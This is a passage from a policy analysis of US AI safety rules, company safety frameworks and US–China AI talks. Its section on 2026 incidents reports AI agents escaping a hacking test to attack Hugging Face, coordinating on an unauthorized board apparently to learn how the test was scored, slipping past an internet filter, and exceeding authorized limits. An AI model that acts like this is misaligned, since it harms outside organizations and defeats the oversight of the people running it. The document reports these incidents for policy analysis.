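OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what protections it requires before a release. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its protections stricter than the other developer's.

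There is a reasonable argument for letting a company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a model without them. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, OpenAI prevents little harm by making its own model refuse the same question. But if every company reserves the right to follow the least careful one, a single reckless release can lower safeguards everywhere. Google DeepMind made a related point in its February 2025 framework, writing that some protections have much less value to society unless other developers adopt them too.

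OpenAI's clause applies to developers in any country, and it is the most direct way China could weaken American safeguards. The House committees reported that Z.ai's newest model rivals Mythos Preview at building exploits once its safeguards are removed. If OpenAI confirmed this, it could argue that the clause's condition had been met. An open-weight model from an American company would have the same effect.

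### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them, even if that meant pausing. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

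Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also complained that the federal government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. In place of the old promise, the company now publishes regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards.

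Version 3.0 took effect on the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use of Claude. A person familiar with the matter told CNN that the two were unrelated. This is probably true, because a revision of this size takes months to prepare and the Pentagon was asking for different concessions.

Kaplan mentioned competitors but did not name China. Chinese models trail American ones by at least six months, so a six-week pause would have only slightly reduced Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek, but it could have put Anthropic behind OpenAI or Google. According to the Los Angeles Times, every major American AI company is racing to be the first to build AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the same newspaper, put OpenAI's value in May 2026 at around $800 billion and that of the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion each.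 Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google for customers, investors and staff, but it hardly competes with Chinese companies for investors or staff.

Politicians saw this pressure early. Leach recounts that at a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, speaking of companies rather than countries, doubted that anyone would pause AI development and compared it to a gold rush in which "everybody's trying to get to the gold".

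### The state laws that passed

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026, large frontier developers in California have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such risks and lets the state fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

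New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois has passed laws on particular uses of AI. It banned AI therapy in August 2025, and since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

Elected legislatures passed all these laws, some over industry objections. Connecticut's governor also signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it. The industry failed to stop the California and New York laws but got much of what it wanted in their contents. Both are weaker than SB 1047 would have been. They mainly require companies to disclose what they do, and neither lets officials stop a release.

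### The incidents of 2026

The strongest pressure for new safeguards came from failures at American companies. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed at finding out how the test scored the agents.

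On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

Both companies then stopped some work:

- On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused one stage of training for two weeks. During that stage its latest models practice tasks for rewards before release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28.
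- On August 31 Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In late September OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that had slipped past an internet filter on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.
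- OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

No regulator ordered these pauses. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter private. Outside investigators and reporters then made the details public. Employees also pressed for restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

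The pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible to stop. OpenAI held back its most capable models while Anthropic and Google were close behind and Trump was warning about second place. But the first pauses lasted only weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Pausing was also easier for OpenAI because its main rival was dealing with similar failures and had stopped some work too.

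### The administration's change of course

The administration became more cautious in the spring of 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Trump's team had once been "far more laissez-faire" about AI risks but had changed within weeks. The newspaper attributed the shift to Mythos, an American model that officials saw as a powerful cyberweapon and that alarmed them more than any Chinese model had.

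The Trump administration responded mostly with voluntary measures. On September 29 Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that committed the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

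The accord became more specific on December 3, when officials met the companies again. They agreed on these dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways.
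- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

The accord creates little accountability. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the committee is part of the company's own board, and the government cannot fine anyone for missing a deadline. But the companies made their promises publicly, so reporters and members of Congress can check in February whether they kept them.

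The FTC has more power over companies than the accord gives anyone. It can demand documents and sue companies that mislead the public. On September 30 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But the FTC's leaders are Trump appointees, and in July they proposed overriding state AI laws.

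Some restrictions address who gets American AI rather than how safely it works. The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models resembled the chip export controls in this respect, and did not require the company to make its models safer for Americans.

### Congress since the November elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). These figures do not show how many people voted over the safety of frontier models, because data centers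 raise local worries about electricity and water.

The main bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's repealed order, and would require them to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the US "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Like Biden, he used US leadership as an argument for a safeguard.

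As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that the bill would override only weaker state laws. If the federal law gave companies ten days to report an incident, a state could set a three-day deadline under Trahan's version but not under the original. Someone would still have to decide whether the state or federal law protects people more.

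Lau and colleagues report that Trahan also wants companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI with little human involvement, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte has said House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill from the summer before they lose their majority on January 3. The bill would write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

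More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to look into the causes of AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. Senior Democrats have promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and from January they will be able to issue subpoenas.

Congress is moving fastest on chips, where China is the direct concern. By early December, leaders of both parties had agreed to attach three bills to the yearly defense act that would tighten limits on sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In 2025 Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that kept a similar measure out of the act, but the company lost support in Washington in November 2026. Rivalry with China can therefore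 produce stricter rules as well as looser ones, though lobbying led by one American company delayed the stricter rules for a year.

### The stated reasons side by side

| Change | Stated reason | Rival named | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | False sense of security; harm to innovation | None | Blocked a safeguard |
| Repeal of Biden's order and new AI policy, January 2025 | Burden on companies; American leadership | None in the new order | Looser |
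| OpenAI's clause, April 2025 | Others may release risky models | "Another frontier AI developer" | Looser, if used |
| Moratorium on state laws, May to July 2025 | Winning the race; one set of rules | China | Failed |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Global dominance in AI | China | Mostly looser |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Safety without stopping growth | None | Stricter |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Winning the race; one set of rules | "Adversaries" | Aimed at looser rules |
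| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Pausing alone would not help | Unnamed competitors | Looser |
| Company pauses, August and September 2026 | The companies' own incidents | None | Stricter for a time |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cooperation instead of regulation | None in the reported terms | Stricter but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act with Trahan's changes, November 2026 | Preventing catastrophe; American leadership | None | Stricter, if passed |
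| Chip export bills, December 2026 | Keeping advanced chips from China | China | Stricter on exports |

### How much of the loosening China caused

If Chinese AI had been three years behind instead of half a year, Trump would probably still have repealed Biden's order, because his party had promised to. Newsom would have had the same reasons for his veto. Technology companies would still have complained about 50 sets of state rules, and Anthropic would still have competed with OpenAI and Google. The campaign against state laws would have lost its most patriotic argument, but that argument was not enough to save the moratorium.

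Rivalry with China probably has more effect by discouraging Congress from passing a federal law that could have held every American developer to the same tests. Anthropic gave up its promise partly because no such law existed, and opponents have cited China for years to argue against one. Fear of China can therefore weaken a company's safeguards even when the company worries only about its American rivals.

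This explanation is weaker because Congress has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, and China was a much smaller part of that debate. Party disagreements, heavy lobbying and disputes over state powers might have been enough to stop an AI law too. The documents that Democrats plan to demand from companies and agencies could help test the explanation by showing whether executives and officials talked about China in private as often as they did in public.

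## Whether the two governments can hold each other to limits

Both governments have a reason to avoid strict rules on AI because they fear each other, and an agreement that bound them both could weaken that reason. President Trump and Xi Jinping have begun to make such agreements. But no court can force a great power to keep its word, so each government has to judge whether the other will comply and whether it could detect cheating.

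### The commitment problem

Two governments can both want a deal and still fail to make one because each expects the other to have a reason to break it later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The US and China have different weaknesses as partners in such a deal.

Congress, courts and reporters can often find out whether US agencies are keeping a president's promise, but the next president can drop it. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran that the Obama administration had negotiated in 2015. A treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, is only somewhat more likely to last. In 2019 Trump withdrew from a 1987 treaty with Moscow on medium-range missiles, after accusing Russia of violating it.

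Xi has no term limit, so he can keep a promise for as long as he wants, but outsiders cannot verify that China is keeping it. In September 2015, he and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal business secrets. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese hacks of American companies around that time, though the decline had started before the agreement. By late 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which China denied.

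A simple example shows how a leader's time in office and the secrecy of the political system interact. Suppose each government gets 3 points for a year in which both keep a limit, 5 for a year in which it secretly cheats while the other keeps the limit, and 1 for a year in which both race. Once one side discovers cheating, both race from then on.

- A leader who thinks ten years ahead gets 30 points by keeping the limit. If he cheats and the other side finds out after a year, he gets 5 + 9 = 14. He gains by cheating only if he can hide it for more than five years.
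- A president with two years left gets 6 points by keeping the limit. If he cheats and the other side finds out after six months, he gets 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. He gains by cheating if he can hide it for more than one year.

With these numbers, foreign inspectors would have five years to catch the long-serving leader cheating, while a president's cheating would have to come to light through American openness within one year. Real presidents also care about what happens after they leave office. If AI could give one country a permanent lead, the other might never be able to punish it for cheating.

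### Whether autocrats pay for breaking their word

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public promise or failing to carry out a threat. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders suffer more because voters can remove them, and that this makes their threats more believable abroad.

Survey experiments support part of this argument. In a 2007 study by Michael Tomz, Americans judged an imaginary president who threatened to stop an invasion and then did nothing. They disapproved of him more than of a president who had stayed out from the start. Jack Levy and colleagues later found that Americans also disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in, which is closer to breaking a promise to limit AI.

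Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats also face audience costs, but from senior officials instead of voters. A leader has to worry about embarrassing these officials if they can work together to remove him. She found that threats from one-party governments worked about as well as threats from democracies, while threats from personal dictators worked less well. China under Xi's predecessors was a one-party government of the kind she described. Xi has since removed so many senior officers that only one general still sits with him on the Central Military Commission, so he probably has less to fear from his colleagues than his predecessors did.

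Public opinion may also restrain Beijing. Jessica Chen Weiss has shown that the government allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after a US spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Protests that are risky to suppress can show a foreign government that China's leaders would find it hard to back down. But nationalist protesters are unlikely to object if China breaks a promise to the US to show restraint.

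Some scholars doubt that audience costs matter much even in democracies. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined past crises and argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to commit them to act. Most of this research is about threats of force. A leader who abandoned a limit on AI could say that the rival had cheated first, and many voters or officials might approve. The political penalty would be even smaller if nobody at home knew about the promise.

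### From Geneva to Washington

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, helped lead the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement.

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the promise. It required little of either government, since neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and the US had made the same pledge with Britain and France in 2022. The promise may also have little protection at home, since Trump's June 2026 memorandum presumably scrapped the Biden rule that kept humans in the president's nuclear decisions. The US has not, however, announced that it is abandoning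 the pledge to Xi.

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited his meeting with Xi with giving the two governments a more pragmatic framework for talks on AI. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, specialists were less sure how much the newly announced channels would achieve.

Each side thought the other was negotiating from weakness. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not think there would be talks on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese state media and commentators later claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. They cited China's AI partnerships with 28 countries. If both sides believe this, each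 will wait for the other to make concessions.

Xi came to the White House on September 24. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

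The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported. This difference is a reason to check American accounts of what Xi accepted against Chinese ones, even though the name itself matters little.

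By November 11 Bessent was saying the dialogue had launched, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up the direct channel for serious incidents.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

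Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The two sides described the result differently:

- Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Lawder and Chiacu reported.
- Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.
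- The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays Xinhua's account, mentions no agreement on military AI.

No joint text on military AI has appeared. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Xi's remark does not contradict Bessent, and the two leaders may well have agreed in private. But each government publicized what it had won from the other. For example, the Chinese communiqué quotes Trump as saying that the US does not support Taiwan's independence, according to the Romanian report *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* from HotNews.ro.

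Beijing did not publish the military promise, so Xi would probably face few consequences at home for breaking it, and a Chinese officer who objected to an autonomous weapon could not cite it. In the US, members of Congress can ask the Pentagon whether its new policy on autonomous weapons fits what Bessent said in a television interview, though his remarks have no legal force.

Bessent also described the limit in two ways, one much stricter than the other. The stricter version requires human involvement in every military decision made with AI, so a ship's gun could not fire at incoming missiles by itself. The looser version is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy that rule by ordering an attack and then letting a thousand drones choose their own targets. It would hardly restrict the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare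 Command.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 28 neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or what "major" meant. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He wants experts to work out in detail how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

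The agreement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi there would never be trouble between their countries while both held power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. The two leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the promise in writing.

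### Trump's rejection of global rules

VOA reported that during the same trip Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, or anything else that would control or stifle it. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's position with Xi's call for human control.

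Trump can reject global rules and still accept an understanding with Xi, because nobody can outvote him in talks between two countries. According to Frudd, he told Fox News that he would not accept regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He could still accept human control of weapons and warnings about accidents under that condition, since they cost companies little. A limit on training frontier models would be much harder to reconcile with it.

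### What an incident channel needs

If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, investigators in Beijing who traced the attack to American servers might conclude that the US government had ordered it. A quick message that it was an accident and that the company was shutting the agents down could prevent retaliation.

The US government can only send that message if the company tells it what happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The US has no such federal rule. California has one, but companies report to the state. China's incident-reporting guidance deals mainly with services offered to the public, so an agent that escaped inside a laboratory might not be covered.

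Companies also have to discover the problem. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to find that its own agents were probably responsible. A government could not have warned anyone sooner unless it had been monitoring the test.

The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo suggests notification when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the target of the Hugging Face attack had been Chinese, the US would have had to report it under Triolo's threshold but might not have had to under Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many minor warnings that important ones are missed, while a high one could delay a warning until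 after the damage is done.

Technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes, would have to run the channel. They would need to judge quickly whether an incident was an accident or an attack, because governments could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants the leaders of both countries to hear quickly about any incident that affects systems for controlling nuclear weapons.

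Evidence that an incident was an accident may contain secrets. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A first message could give the time, the affected computers and whether the agents were still running, without including the model's parameters or describing the software flaw the model had used. But a suspicious government might want those details before accepting that the incident was an accident.

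Rivals have made similar agreements before. In 1971 the US and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. The US and China already have ways to call each other, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his US counterpart.

A government must also be willing to admit its own side's mistakes. Frudd quotes Bessent as claiming in November that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from" Chinese models. The claim was wrong, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Officials who blame China for every attack may find it awkward to report an American accident to Beijing.

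Sam Bresnick, who studies the PLA at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic first goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The two governments could also test how quickly each side answers on the channel by using an invented incident, which would reveal no real secrets.

### Limits the two sides could check

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and only a few factories can make them. Governments could keep a register of who owns each chip. Software on the chip could also help show where it is by answering a coded message from a server whose location is known. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a message from a server in Singapore and the chip's answer take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, so it could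 be in Malaysia but not in Beijing.

A chip register works only for chips whose makers or owners cooperate. Washington could require Nvidia to take part, but Beijing would have to require the same of Huawei, whose chips will matter more as China makes more of its own. A register also would not show what the chips are doing.

Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites because they need power lines, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. The two governments could agree to declare every training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Running at about 40 percent of their top speed, 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take a little over three months to reach that threshold and would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images could show the building, but not whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

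To check whether AI training stayed within agreed limits, inspectors would need some access to the chips used for it. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training runs, and the inspectors would check whether fingerprints from randomly chosen chips matched the record.

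Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of a country's chips had taken part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But the sample would have to come from all the country's chips, including any that the government had hidden, and neither government has agreed to let the other's inspectors in. Better algorithms could also let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, so officials would have to keep lowering the threshold.

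The two governments could test each other's models without inspecting data centers. American testers can already download Chinese open-weight models and examine them without Beijing's permission. Chinese testers can only use the closed American models through the companies' services, so they would need special access to test those models without filters. Joint tests could show whether a model helps people make biological weapons or attack networks, but not whether a company has a stronger model in reserve. Some models also seem to recognize tests and may behave differently in ordinary use.

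### Why weapon software is harder to check

A limit on autonomous weapons is much harder to verify than a limit on training. A single software setting might determine whether a drone needs a person to approve each target or can attack without approval, and its crew could change that setting within hours of an inspection. Inspectors would also need to see the weapon's software, and knowledge of that software could help an enemy jam or deceive the weapon.

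Even after an attack, investigators might not be able to tell whether a person had chosen the target. A military could keep tamper-proof records of each approval, but it would be very unlikely to share them with an enemy during a war. And a record that an officer approved a strike does not prove that he had time to think about it.

Neither government therefore has a good way to check the promise in Bessent's account of Shenzhen. The promise can still have some value if both governments want to keep control of their own weapons, as they do with nuclear weapons. But in a war over Taiwan, radio jamming would give each side a strong reason to let its drones attack on their own, and each could suspect that the other had already done so.

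Limits on large training runs would be easier to check but would restrict the competition more, because the US would have to give up some of its advantage in computing power. Trump and Xi have not announced any such limit.

### Talks with other countries

The US set out its own principles in February 2023 in a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Countries that join it promise to test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and make sure people can switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. More than 50 countries have joined, but China has not.

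The US and China have both stopped endorsing the statements produced by a series of international summits on responsible military AI. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, both countries endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, the US endorsed a more detailed plan but China did not. In February 2026, according to Reuters, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration of 20 principles, but the US and China did not sign.

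Talks on a legal instrument on autonomous weapons are held in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026. At their review conference from November 16 to 21, 2026, the members agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

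The US, Russia and China had described their positions in papers for earlier rounds of the talks:

| Country | New rules | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing law of war should be the basis; in 2023 it proposed draft articles with several allies | A weapon should carry out its commander's intentions, which need not mean a person approves each attack |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, so a new treaty is unnecessary | Each country should decide how its people control weapons |
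| China | A treaty is possible when conditions are right | Ban only "unacceptable" weapons, which it defines narrowly |

China's version of a ban on autonomous weapons would cover almost nothing, although its position sounds the most favorable to one. A 2022 Chinese paper calls a weapon unacceptable if it has all five of these features: it is lethal, needs no human involvement throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. The ban would not cover a drone that hunts tanks on its own if its operator could call it back. China would give up very little, because no military has much use for a weapon that it cannot stop and that may attack its own troops.

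The US has become more opposed to new rules under Trump. It voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but in November 2025 it joined Russia and three other countries in voting against one that 156 countries supported. In September 2026 the US and Russia got the Geneva draft's requirement for human checks on targets removed. Two months later, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. If Trump meant that as a firm rule, his diplomats could propose restoring the requirement.

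Other governments could negotiate a stronger treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Geneva talks, so that no single country could block it. Many did this for landmines in 1997. The US, Russia and China all stayed out of that treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too.
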